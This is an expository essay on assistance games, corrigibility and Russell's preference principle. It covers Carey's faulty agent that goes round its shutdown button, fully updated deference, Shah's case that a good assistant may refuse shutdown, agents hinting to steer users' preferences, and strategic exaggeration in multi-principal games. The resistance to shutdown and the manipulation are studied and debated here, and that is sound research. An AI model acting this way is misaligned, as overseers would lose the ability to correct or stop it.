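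The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Even if it listens to the human's orders and updates its beliefs correctly, its choice will not change. In 5 per cent of games the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Nobody can earn more than 2 in the game, so the human's average payoff is negative whatever orders she gives.

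Carey then gives the human a shutdown command that she can use after the agent has started toward the risky action but before it does harm. The command doesn't help, because the faulty agent treats it as more evidence about θ, and no value of θ makes shutting down look better than going on. If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, she can order the safe action first and shutdown second. A sound agent then takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts toward the risky action, is forced to stop, and earns 0, so she gets 0.9 on average.

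The hard-coded version works only if the agent can't avoid the place where it receives the command, because a faulty agent that knows about the hard-coding will go round the button if it can. Carey tried some familiar repairs. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound agent shut itself down too, so it benefits nobody. Another repair, *utility indifference*, gives the agent a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected to receive by continuing. In Carey's simple version, the agent stays near the button if avoiding it has a slight disadvantage, but goes round it if avoiding it brings a tiny benefit, such as spare parts. He left finding a satisfactory version as an open problem.

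The theorems about the off-switch game still hold, since they assume an agent with the correct prior and reward function. But Carey pointed out that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed. He called the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommended a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would still work if the rest of the system contained large errors.

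He also found a gap in Milli's check for missing features, in which the agent obeys for a while and measures how well it predicts the human's orders. Suppose the agent's model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. If the human always orders the good one, the agent predicts her orders perfectly and passes the check, then does the bad one forever. This means no one can shut the agent down if the good action was shutting down.

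### Fully updated deference

The agent in Carey's example has a bug, but researchers at MIRI argued that even an agent without one may refuse to stop, because it expects to learn what people want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains their argument with an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

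In an example with invented numbers, the agent values the result at 100 if it makes the right thing and at 0 if it makes a wrong thing. If it lets people switch it off, they will make the right thing themselves, but less efficiently, for a result it values at 60. Guessing is worth only 33 on average, so at this stage the agent's uncertainty leads it to prefer being switched off.

But the agent can also keep away from the switch, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then earn 100. This is better than 60 if the study reduces its payoff by less than 40. Once the agent has finished studying, it has no reason to defer, which is why the problem is called *fully updated deference*. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now, while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell's group had noticed this problem in the off-switch paper. In their game, the switch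 is the agent's only source of information about the objective, and they wrote that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

If one of the three theories is true, people end up with what they wanted. The danger is that all three are false. People may care a little about the colour of their paperclips and a great deal about things that none of the theories includes. In the Astral Codex Ten version, the agent asks people their favourite colour, hears that it is red, kills them all, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

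Making the agent believe that it can't learn any more by watching people might prevent this, but it would also remove the agent's reason to let them switch it off, because the agent has that reason only if it thinks their behaviour is informative. If their reaching for the switch is evidence about the true reward, then so are their other actions, and the agent can learn from those while staying switched on.

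Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell thought the critics undervalued the step from writing down human preferences to writing down a rule for learning them, just as someone asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number makes progress by supplying a proven algorithm. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule which correctly learned human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences. But he argued that if the rule leads to the wrong reward, the agent is no easier to shut down because it reached that reward by studying humans. Russell also maintained that the agent would eventually let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

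### Is it bad that the agent refuses?

Shah thought it was fine that a good assistant might not let its principal turn it off. If a toddler in a fit of anger wishes her parents were dead, parents who are perfectly devoted to her will not kill themselves, because that would be bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had similarly argued that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show her a big red off switch.

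Shah also thought that a well-specified agent would do many of the other things people want from a corrigible agent, and would spend a very long time learning about their wishes before doing anything drastic.

The comparison with parents assumes that the parents understand the toddler's interests better than she does. An agent whose Θ leaves out the true reward parameters will refuse to stop just as confidently, and for reasons that sound just as caring. Shah conceded much of this. He thought assistance games might have narrow safety margins, partly because an agent unwilling to be switched off might leave people unable to correct a slightly wrong model. He suggested that, ideally, researchers would use an AI's own capabilities to find a good human model while they could still turn it off.

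Ivan Vendrov defended the assistance-game approach against this argument, which he thought combined problems that should be kept separate. He pointed out that the standard example gives zero probability to what people really want. Everyone who favours uncertainty about rewards already agrees that the true reward must have some probability, so this is a problem with the choice of prior. If the prior does include the true reward and the agent still refuses to shut down, it refuses because it believes that shutting down would be worse for people by their own standards. People would want it to refuse if that belief is true, and otherwise the agent's error is a false belief.

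Vendrov considered where the false belief might come from. An error in the source code could cause it, but almost any approach to alignment is vulnerable to that. He took more seriously the possibility that competition favours AI systems that act effectively over those that believe true things, so that a system with accurate beliefs about its own uncertainty would lose out. This could be a good reason to doubt the approach, but he didn't think it had much to do with deference.

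Vendrov's argument moves the difficulty without reducing it, as he largely acknowledged. He agreed with Shah that uncertainty about rewards puts all the complexity of alignment into the parts that the designer has to specify, and he was not sure whether this was progress. Christiano replied that many researchers are resigned to getting the prior wrong. They want corrigibility so that they don't have to get it right, and fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about rewards doesn't remove that requirement. Christiano also reported that Russell hoped cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that each generation of machines would have a good enough model of people. Vendrov replied that they perhaps disagreed only about teaching, since he would rather show newcomers the problems with the prior and the human model than tell them that assistance games violate corrigibility.

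Christiano and Vendrov were largely describing the same fact from different perspectives. Whether it is a problem depends on what a designer wanted from the game. If she believes Θ contains the true reward, an agent that sometimes overrules people is behaving as she intended. But the game does not provide a safeguard in case she left that reward out.

### Proving that an agent will stop

Neth argues from his examples that any guarantee that an agent will always defer needs assumptions about how it reasons and what it can know. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, make it possible to prove a lot, but real agents may not satisfy them, and little can be proved from weak ones. He allows that some set of assumptions might be both realistic and strong enough, but thinks people know too little about future AI to be confident of this. He also notes that the off-switch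 game was supposed to free designers from specifying the reward function correctly. But when signals can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

Some recent work gives up the idea that deference should emerge from uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) criticizes methods that combine all of an agent's objectives into one learned score, because nothing then ensures that obeying the off switch will outweigh doing the task when the two conflict. Its agents have several separately learned scores instead. It proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, it bounds the probability that they violate any safety requirement, provided that the learned scores and the planning are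 accurate to within a given error. One requirement is that any successor the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands, which Carey's agents had no incentive to ensure.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. It extends the off-switch problem to several agents and specifies their beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the human is. In particular cases, these beliefs produce the corrigible behaviour the designers want.

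The separately learned scores still have to be accurate, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents this as the main remaining problem. It is a smaller problem than learning everything a person values, because there are only a few scores and designers can test each one. However, an agent with a score for obeying the off switch is no longer a pure assistance-game agent, whose only reward is the human's. Its designers gave stopping a value of its own, so it stops whether or not it has worked out that stopping is good for the human.

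## Ask what follows from making human preferences the only objective

An agent with a separate score for obeying its off switch breaks a rule that Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL paper, has proposed for AI systems in general. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, sets out three principles, which amount to this:

1. A machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
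2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell meant his three principles as a guide for researchers and developers, not as laws for a machine to look up and obey. Assistance games satisfy all three, and his later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* presents the games as a more precise version of the same idea. But a designer can use the games without accepting the preference principle, which makes satisfying human preferences the machine's only objective. Most of the controversy about that principle is over the word "only".

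### Everything a person cares about

Russell uses "preference" to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. If someone were shown two films, each depicting in full detail a future life she might lead, she could say which life she prefers, or that she doesn't mind. Her preferences are what such answers would express.

Russell illustrates his principles with much smaller games. In *Human Compatible*, a robot called Robbie tries to learn how a woman called Harriet values paperclips against staples, or whether she prefers an aisle seat to a window seat. A single number could describe each preference. An agent that melts down Harriet's bicycle for its metal plays the paperclip game perfectly, but it violates the preference principle, because Harriet cares about her bicycle. So anyone who adopts the principle has chosen the ambitious reading of θ, even when the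 example is small.

Russell's cautionary tale has the same structure. A household robot has to feed hungry children, finds the refrigerator empty, and cooks the cat, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Under the preference principle, the sentimental value counts whether or not the robot's designers thought to include it.

Under this principle, a machine should take a great deal into account, but Russell does not want to give machines a moral code. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he answers the objection that human values are too diverse for any single formula by saying that nobody he knows in alignment thinks there is one universal set to install. He would rather say "preferences" than "values" because he means only how much somebody wants something, whether a pizza or a way of life. A machine would learn what everybody wants, with a separate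 model for each person, and add no judgement of its own. A robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there, but it would not take on vegetarianism as its own value, so it could still cook meat for the neighbours if its owner lent it to them.

### The machine's own interests

Under the preference principle, a machine gives no weight to its own welfare or survival. It may still look after itself, because its owner would have to pay for repairs or because it can't help anyone once it has broken down. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics separately require a robot to protect its own existence. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell called this requirement unnecessary, since a machine that serves people already has a reason to stay in working order. He also thinks an independent wish to survive would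 be harmful, because it would give the machine an incentive that doesn't quite match human welfare.

He justifies this by saying that people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. He would require a robot to sacrifice itself to save a human life, although we don't normally require this of a person.

Making human preferences the robot's only objective is easy to accept if the robot has no subjective experience. But *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) mentions the possibility that some AI systems will have moral standing, in which case they might have rights that alignment would violate, perhaps including some say over their own values. Russell took this possibility seriously when Robert Wiblin raised it in an interview. If machines really had subjective experiences, he said, people might be unable to go ahead with the enterprise at all,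 because keeping control could mean inflicting unlimited suffering. Wiblin suggested designing machines to be extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell didn't think that was right either, since we would object to drugging human beings so that they were happy to be servants forever.

His answer is about whether people should build such machines, which the preference principle doesn't address. Once built, a machine that followed the principle would consider its own pain only as far as that pain bothered some human.

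### Promises, rights and rules

Russell thinks designers should build consequentialist machines, which choose actions by their expected results. He sees little sense in building a machine that follows a moral rule even when the result is very bad for people. Rules are still useful because they save calculation. A chess program wins more games by following a catalogue of standard openings than by working out every game from the first move. Likewise, a machine in a complicated world may serve people better if it routinely keeps its promises.

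A machine stops following a rule of this kind once it learns enough. Suppose an agent has promised its principal not to read her diary. Reading it would help the agent serve her, which is worth 5 to her. The agent thinks a breach is equally likely to cost her 2 or 10, an average of 6, so it keeps the promise. Then it sees her leave the diary open on the kitchen table for a month, and it raises the probability of the lower cost to 90 per cent. The average cost falls to 2.8, and the agent reads the diary. Fully updated deference has the same structure, because the agent defers only until it has learned enough.

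Russell has several replies to people who find this alarming. He says that some people care a great deal about rules, so their distress when somebody breaks one counts as a consequence, though not one of infinite weight. He also denies that a consequentialist would kill one person to give five others his organs, because such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone.

The insecurity depends on people finding out, so the usual rejoinder is to imagine a single case that nobody discovers. Under Russell's broad definition of preferences, a secret breach still counts against the machine's plan, because people care about what actually happens to their bodies and diaries as well as what they hear about it. But the breach has only finite weight, so a large enough benefit will outweigh it.

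He considers it incoherent to object that consequentialism would have terrible consequences, since anyone who follows it to a terrible result has misapplied it. That is a good answer to people who predict chaos, but not to someone who thinks the principal is entitled to a private diary even if it would do her good for someone else to read it. That person objects to weighing her privacy against a benefit at all.

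Even so, the principle protects far more than it may seem to. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, a crude consequentialist robot would carry her to the top. A better one would know that she wants the challenge, so it would check her equipment, stay within reach, and perhaps accept an appreciable risk that she will die. Russell thinks human autonomy is safe for the same reason. People don't want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie somebody's shoelaces, as a parent eventually does. But the machine would protect people's independence only because they want it, and only as much as they want it.

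### Animals and people not yet born

Russell says his machines are meant to benefit people rather than, say, cockroaches. The machines give weight to animals because people care about animals.

A machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences might have to choose between two ways of keeping hens. The cheaper way is worth 10 more to people but causes the hens 30 units of suffering on the same scale. If people care about a hen's suffering a tenth as much as their own, the suffering bothers them by 3, and the machine chooses the cheaper way. If they came to care about it half as much as their own, it would bother them by 15, and the machine would choose the other way. The hens' suffering affects the decision only to the extent that people care about it.

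Russell defends this result. He argues that giving animals additional weight would mean building machines that care more about animals than humans do, a position he finds hard to sustain. He expects animals to benefit anyway, since much of the harm people do to them comes from short-sighted decisions that also work against human interests. If people later decide to give animals much more weight, the machines will adapt.

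His defence is weakest if people's present concern for animals is badly mistaken. Dale and Saad discuss a family of arguments that some of our attitudes are mistaken, or at least unjustified. If you learned that your belief that baobab trees are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it, the belief might still be true, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. In *evolutionary debunking arguments*, the pill is natural selection, which favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. At least one philosopher has used this to argue that we have no justification for favouring our own species. Dale and Saad stress that such arguments are extremely controversial.

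A supporter of the preference principle can reply that people can consider the argument and change their minds, and the machine will then act on their new preferences. Some people also want their attitudes to reflect the best available evidence, and a machine serving them might have to weigh the argument on their behalf. But if people hear the argument and don't care, the machine has to ignore it, even if it is sound.

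People who don't exist yet are a harder case. Russell says that his simple starting point, treating everyone equally, needs many elaborations, and that perhaps the most important is how to account for the possibly vast number of people not yet born. A machine can't learn from their behaviour, and its actions may affect how many of them there will be. If θ represents only the preferences of people alive today, future generations count only as much as living people care about them. To count their preferences directly, a designer has to amend the principle and then estimate what those people will want.

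### Cruel, mistaken and addicted choices

A machine that learns from human behaviour won't necessarily copy human vices. Russell compares it to a criminologist, who studies criminals without becoming one. In his example, an official demands bribes because his salary won't cover his children's university education. A machine that watches him learns how much he wants his children to be educated and looks for ways to help him without making anyone else worse off.

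This works because the official takes bribes as a means to something harmless. But some people want others to suffer for its own sake. Russell imagines a sadistic Harriet whose robot serves only her. The robot would look for legal or undetectable ways to hurt people and report back so that she could enjoy their suffering. He accepts that machines may have to treat such people differently, and his later paper lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems.

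A designer could count Harriet's pleasure in hurting people and rely on her victims' losses to outweigh it. They usually would, but not if her pleasure were enormous and each victim suffered only a little. The designer could instead tell the machine to disregard any preference for somebody else's loss. But the machine would then also disregard a tennis player's wish to beat her opponent and a crime victim's wish to see her attacker go to prison. To exclude only the sadist, the designer needs a view about which ill wishes are legitimate, and she can't get that view from a list of what people want.

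The same difficulty arises with people who harm only themselves. A principal who smokes may enjoy it and think it worth the risk, or she may be addicted and wish she didn't smoke. The agent gives each explanation a probability of one half. If both predict that she will smoke on nine evenings out of ten, those probabilities will not change, however long the agent watches her.

What she says can help the agent judge whether she is addicted. Suppose an addicted person is three times as likely as a contented smoker to say that she wants to give up. When she says it, the agent's probability that she is addicted rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But both the figure of three and the assumption that her remark, rather than her smoking, expresses her real preference come from the designer's theory of addiction. Someone with a different theory could treat the remark as politeness towards a doctor.

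Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make this criticism of preferences in general. A preference ordering records that somebody put her career before her relationships, but it is the same whether she did so from ambition or social pressure. Economists and philosophers have proposed many repairs, such as disregarding choices influenced by addiction, or asking what people would choose with full information. Edelman and colleagues answer that each repair relies on judgments from outside the theory, because somebody has to decide which influences disqualify a choice and what counts as full information, and the preferences themselves don't settle it.

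*The Specification Trap* applies this point to assistance games. A person might choose A over B out of deep commitment, on a whim, through a misunderstanding, or to influence what the machine does next, and no amount of further behaviour will show what she *ought* to choose. Assistance games avoid this problem by assuming that she has a utility function and then estimating it, but that assumption is already a claim about what matters.

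I think this objection is weaker against Russell than it seems, because he wants machines to give people what they want and isn't trying to derive what they ought to want. But the smoker example shows that even this more modest goal requires deciding which of a person's choices reflect what she wants. Those decisions are part of the human model, where they look like claims about psychology.

### Steering what people want

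Preferences change over time, and machines can influence them. Russell's example is the software that decides what people see on social media. Its objective is to get clicks, and predictable people are easier to get clicks from, so it can do this better by altering users' tastes than by following them. His later paper claims only that this may be contributing to polarization. The software is not an assistance-game agent, because its objective is clicks rather than the user's reward. But a machine whose objective is to satisfy preferences has a similar incentive to make people easier to satisfy. Russell lists preventing this among the open problems, and in *Human Compatible* he calls the changeability of preferences a serious philosophical challenge to the idea of provably beneficial AI.

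Whether a CIRL agent would steer what it learns is disputed, and the answer depends on what the designer takes θ to be. Suppose a principal wants either paperclips or staples, and the other item is worth nothing to her. The agent can make either 60 paperclips or 90 staples, and each item she wants is worth 1. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants paperclips. If it asks her plainly, she will tell the truth. If it asks "Staples, as usual?", five in seven people who want paperclips will go along with the suggestion, so the chance that she says "staples" rises from 30 to 80 per cent.

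| What the designer built | Average reward after a plain question | Average reward after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is for making whatever she ends up asking for | 69 | 84 |
| The reward depends on what she wanted all along, and the agent knows what the hint does | 69 | 42 |
| The reward depends on what she wanted all along, and the agent thinks the hint does nothing | 69 | 39 |

An agent rewarded for satisfying the human's final request will hint that she should ask for staples, because staples are easier for it to supply. If it instead aims at what she wanted all along and understands how the hint affects her answer, it will ask plainly, because the answer "staples" after a hint would tell it so little that it would make paperclips anyway. In a standard CIRL game, θ is fixed and the agent's model of the human is correct, so its belief after asking, averaged over the answers it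 might get, is the same as its belief before. The agent therefore can't expect to push its own beliefs in a convenient direction.

The agent that misunderstands the hint expects 69 whether or not it hints, so it has no reason to steer her or to avoid steering her. It will hint if the hinting question is slightly quicker to ask, and she then gets 39 on average.

Russell's third principle allows more than one of these designs. He treats behaviour as evidence about preferences, but he also uses it to define them, since a preference that could never affect any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless. The agent will ask plainly if the designer means the choices people would make without the machine's influence, and hint if she means the choices they eventually make.

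Fixing θ also avoids the problem that an assistant can change real people's preferences. Suppose an assistant chooses a woman's reading for ten weeks. She likes difficult novels, and it can find her one worth 5 to her each week, for a total of 50. It could instead spend two weeks, worth nothing to her, getting her hooked on thrillers, which would then be worth 8 a week, for a total of 64. If the designer scores each week by the tastes she has that week, the assistant will get her hooked on thrillers.

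If the designer scores every week by the reader's original tastes, under which a thriller is worth only 1, getting her hooked on thrillers earns 8 and the assistant sticks to novels. But if she discovers poetry by herself and loves it, the assistant still brings novels and has a reason to talk her out of the poetry class.

A sensible rule would treat the thrillers and the poetry differently. Edelman and colleagues want a representation of values that can distinguish a change a person would endorse on reflection from drift under pressure or manipulation. Neither way of scoring the reading assistant makes that distinction, so the designer has to add it. The distinction also matters for Russell's confidence about autonomy. He fears a future in which people let machines do everything and lose their skills and sense of purpose, and he relies on people not wanting that future. If they gradually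 came to want it, a machine that followed their current preferences would help bring it about.

### Other things a machine could aim at

Preferences are one of several possible targets for alignment. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six, which we can apply to the principal who asks for a bottle that may harm her:

| Target | What decides whether the agent brings the bottle |
|---|---|
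| Instructions | Her words, taken literally |
| Intentions | What she meant by them |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she would choose |
| Informed preferences | What she would choose if she were rational and knew what was in it |
| Interests | What is good for her, whether or not she would choose it |
| Values | What is morally right |

Russell's principle is closest to informed preferences. He doesn't equate preferences with behaviour, because he expects people to make mistakes. The films in his thought experiment also show each life in enough detail for the viewer to know what she is choosing. Christiano's idealized sense of what a principal "wants" is similar, falling somewhere between intentions and informed preferences.

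A designer could try to make θ stand for any of the six, but CIRL's assumption that the human knows θ becomes less plausible further down the list. People generally know what they meant by a request but are much less likely to know what is good for them or what is morally right.

Dale and Saad doubt that preferences are the right target. Some people are sociopaths or sadists, and given humanity's moral record, Dale and Saad think aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They suspect that preferences are popular partly because social scientists know how to measure them and machine learning researchers know how to extract them, neither of which makes preferences the right target. It may be better for a machine to aim at what is good or fair, but nobody knows how to specify that in a form a machine can use.

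They also think the right target may depend on what the system can affect. If a personal assistant can significantly affect only its owner, there may be nothing wrong with following her preferences, but no single person's whims should direct a system that could shape the whole future of humanity. If they are right, the preference principle is most defensible for assistants with limited influence, although Russell wrote it mainly with very powerful machines in mind. They also think CIRL doesn't solve the problem that debunking arguments pose, because an agent can't learn the proper response to such an argument by observing people when the experts disagree about it.

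In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an assistant should maximize anybody's preferences. They argue that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. An accountant, for example, serves her client but doesn't falsify his receipts, even if he wants her to. An assistant held to such a standard would leave the diary closed unless its principal gave it permission, even after learning that she hardly minds. One difficulty is that the role of a very capable machine is new, whereas accountancy has had a long time to develop its rules. Another is that people will bring their preferences to the negotiation.

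Even a designer who is happy with preferences faces a problem if values are incommensurable, because there would then be no true θ for the agent to discover. The usual technical reply is to give the agent several scores and have it reject an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. *The Specification Trap* argues that this merely postpones the problem, because several options will normally remain and the agent has to do something. It can weigh the scores against each other after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which becomes impractical as decisions multiply.

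Asking is less of a burden if the hard choices are rare. A person may have to choose between her career and a friendship only a few times in her life, and she would probably want to make the choice herself. An agent that left such choices to her would be a good assistant, but it would no longer be maximizing the realization of her preferences, because on this view there is nothing to maximize in those cases.

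Edelman and colleagues add that a ranking omits people's reasons. Two groups may disagree about whether free speech should come before content moderation, and each can give arguments that might persuade the other. Their rankings would show only that they differ, as if the disagreement were a matter of taste. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which would record what a value is for and how it supports other values. They say such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

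### Using CIRL without the preference principle

A designer can avoid most of these disputes by using CIRL as a model of one task while rejecting the claim that human preferences should be a machine's only objective. The dispute about incommensurable values, for example, rarely arises when the task is choosing stationery. She can leave the treatment of animals to the law and her company's supplier rules, and the interests of future generations to politics.

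The designer can also make a promise binding without giving it any weight, by leaving "read the diary" out of the agent's possible actions. The agent will then never compare the value of privacy with the value of reading, however much it learns about its principal. A designer who accepts the preference principle would need to show that people prefer this restriction, all things considered, while one who rejects the principle can impose the restriction simply because diaries are private.

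*The Specification Trap* accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for systems of this kind, which are bounded tools that do a particular task while people monitor them from outside. Its strongest warnings are about autonomous systems whose actions change the world their specification was written for.

The designer still has to deal with influence, since the agent that hinted about staples had only a narrow θ. She also has to specify what the agent must not do, such as melting down the bicycle. Russell hoped to spare designers this job by having the machine learn for itself what people care about, such as their cats.

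## Ask whose preferences count

A machine that learns what its owner cares about will spare her cat, but whether it spares the neighbour's cat depends on whose preferences it is trying to satisfy. Intent alignment concerns an AI and its operator, and a CIRL game has only one human, but Russell's preference principle covers human preferences in general. A designer who moves from one person to many has to decide what the machine should do when people want different things, which the two-player game doesn't cover.

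### The loyal machine and the impartial machine

Russell begins with a machine that serves only its owner. In his example, Harriet forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to meet a secretary-general that evening. Her robot, Robbie, saves the anniversary dinner by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane.

If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie has reason not to inconvenience them, because their inconvenience lowers her reward and therefore his. If she is indifferent to them, he has no reason to hold back and may steal from strangers' bank accounts for her. Making Harriet legally liable would only give him a reason to avoid detection. Even a law-abiding Robbie would push into queues, and he would walk past someone having a heart attack to keep her ice cream from melting. Russell thinks societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws every day to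 close the loopholes such machines found. Yet Robbie is playing his CIRL game perfectly and is intent aligned.

Russell then imagines a Robbie who weighs everyone's preferences equally. When Harriet comes home hungry and asks for dinner, Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one. Russell therefore proposes a compromise in which Robbie considers everyone but has some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid for him, and society may have to compensate her when it wants his help. He does not say how much loyalty is right, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists how to treat several people's interests as an open problem.

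In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that giving Harriet's preferences any extra weight could lead Robbie to steal or jump queues for her again. Suppose four people are waiting at a checkout, and each customer, including Robbie, takes one minute. Pushing to the front saves Harriet four minutes and makes each of the others wait one minute longer. With equal weights, Robbie is indifferent, so the slightest extra weight on Harriet makes him push in. If the others also resent it as much as losing another half-minute each, he pushes in only when her weight is more than 1.5 times theirs. Modest extra weight on Harriet therefore brings back actions that harm others about as much as they help her, but not those that harm others much more.

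Hanson also thought Russell imagined Harriet as the only person with an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and discourage it. That would protect robot owners better than people who can't afford one.

### Adding up several people's rewards

People can conflict even when they have the same preferences. Russell points out that if everyone wants to rule the universe, most people will be disappointed.

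To handle conflicts, a designer needs a reward parameter for each person and a rule that turns all their rewards into one number for the agent to maximize. Economists call this rule a *social welfare function*. It is a ninth item to add to the eight in the definition of a CIRL game. One common kind gives each person a weight and adds up the results:

W = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Suppose Ann and Ben share the office agent, which can make staples, paperclips or a mixture. Their rewards in this table come from an example by Fickinger and colleagues.

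| | Staples | Mixture | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worth to Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total with weights of 0.5 each | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total with 0.75 for Ann, 0.25 for Ben | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Total with 0.25 for Ann, 0.75 for Ben | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The agent makes staples if the weight on Ann's preferences is above ⅔, paperclips if it is below ⅓, and a mixture in between. It could know both Ann's and Ben's preferences completely and still not know which weights to use.

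The economist John Harsanyi argued that the rule for combining people's preferences has to be a weighted sum. He assumed that each person, and the agent acting for them, chooses between gambles by expected utility, and that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the agent should be too. Suppose the agent can toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets a prize worth 1 to the winner, or split the prize so that each gets 0.5. Ann and Ben each expect 0.5 either way, so they are indifferent, and the agent must be too. A sum meets this requirement because the total is 1 in both cases, but a rule based only on the worse-off person's result scores the coin toss at 0 and the split at 0.5. Someone who thinks the split is fairer will reject Harsanyi's second assumption.

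The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that an impersonal agent should make them equal.

His theorem also needs everyone to have the same beliefs about the facts. Russell gives an example in which they don't. Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie can please both by promising the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. In general, the agent has to change each person's weight in proportion to how well that person's beliefs predict what happens. If Alice gave sunshine a probability of 10 per cent and Bob gave it 90 per cent, a sunny day would change their weights from equal to one to nine in Bob's favour. Good forecasters therefore gradually get more say, and few people would propose that as a principle of fairness.

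Weighting people's preferences equally also differs from weighting their well-being equally, because people care about each other. Suppose Bob cares about Alice's well-being half as much as his own, and Alice doesn't care about his. Adding their utilities counts her well-being 1.5 times and his once, so the machine favours Alice because Bob is kinder. Russell answers that in this model Bob would resist any attempt to take resources from Alice and give them to him, since it would make him less happy overall.

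### Comparing the strength of preferences

Adding people's rewards makes sense only if the rewards are on the same scale. If we multiply all of Ben's rewards by ten, he makes the same choices, but with equal weights, paperclips now beat the mixture by 6 to 4.4. This problem does not arise in a one-person game, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best pair of policies unchanged.

The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow both denied that the strength of preferences could be compared between people. Russell illustrates the difficulty with pinpricks and lollipops. Alice will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, whether she values a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1 or values them at +1000 and −1000. An agent that learns about people only from such choices cannot find out which values are hers.

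Russell is less pessimistic than Jevons and Arrow because he suspects that people's scales usually don't differ by very large factors. A machine could start with a broad range of guesses and narrow it with evidence from neuroscience, or compare pleasures and pains with something people have in roughly equal amounts, such as time. Even accurate comparisons might not settle what to do. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, whose pleasures and pains are far more intense than anyone else's, so that maximizing total utility means giving him everybody's resources. Russell notes that humans are already utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria.

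Fickinger and colleagues make the rewards comparable by assuming that each person's rewards add up to 1, as Ann's and Ben's do. This is convenient, but it gives somebody who hardly cares what the agent makes as much influence as somebody whose job depends on it. A designer who makes this assumption is therefore making a decision about fairness, even though it looks like a purely mathematical step.

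### Reasons to exaggerate

Fickinger, Russell and their coauthors introduced *multi-principal assistance games*, in which one agent acts for several humans, each with a private reward. The agent tries to maximize a combination of all the rewards, while each human tries to maximize her own, so the players no longer share a payoff. Strictly speaking, these games don't meet *AssistanceZero*'s definition of an assistance game.

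A single human does best by teaching the agent as well as possible, but when there are several, one of them can gain by misleading it. Suppose the office agent asks Ann and Ben to rate staples, paperclips and a mixture with three numbers that add up to 1, and makes whatever has the highest total. If both are honest, it makes the mixture and each of them gets 0.4. If Ben instead rates the mixture at 0.1 and paperclips at 0.9, paperclips win and he gets 0.6, while Ann gets nothing. If Ann exaggerates to the same extent, staples and paperclips tie, the agent tosses a coin, and each of them expects 0.3. Each does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but when both exaggerate, both do worse than if they had been honest.

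A better rule for combining their answers would not remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that nearly every method of collective choice gives somebody a reason to act strategically. Fickinger and colleagues applied his theorem to a game in which several people demonstrate what they want and the agent then acts. If the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people giving them, nobody needs to think about what the others will do only if the rule limits the agent to two possible outcomes, lets a single person choose, or picks at random among rules of these two kinds.

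They also considered whether strategic demonstrations might be too hard to work out in practice. They found a fast way to compute one, at least against a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, and tried a version of it on a small simulated grid. One simulated person valued the first two of the map's three features and didn't care about the third. When the other person cared only about the first feature, the first person's best policy was to demonstrate honestly. When the other person cared only about the third, she did better by taking a path she would never have chosen for herself.

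Their real-life example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extremely racist messages. Tay also had different kinds of principals, since its creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person and its users mainly wanted entertainment.

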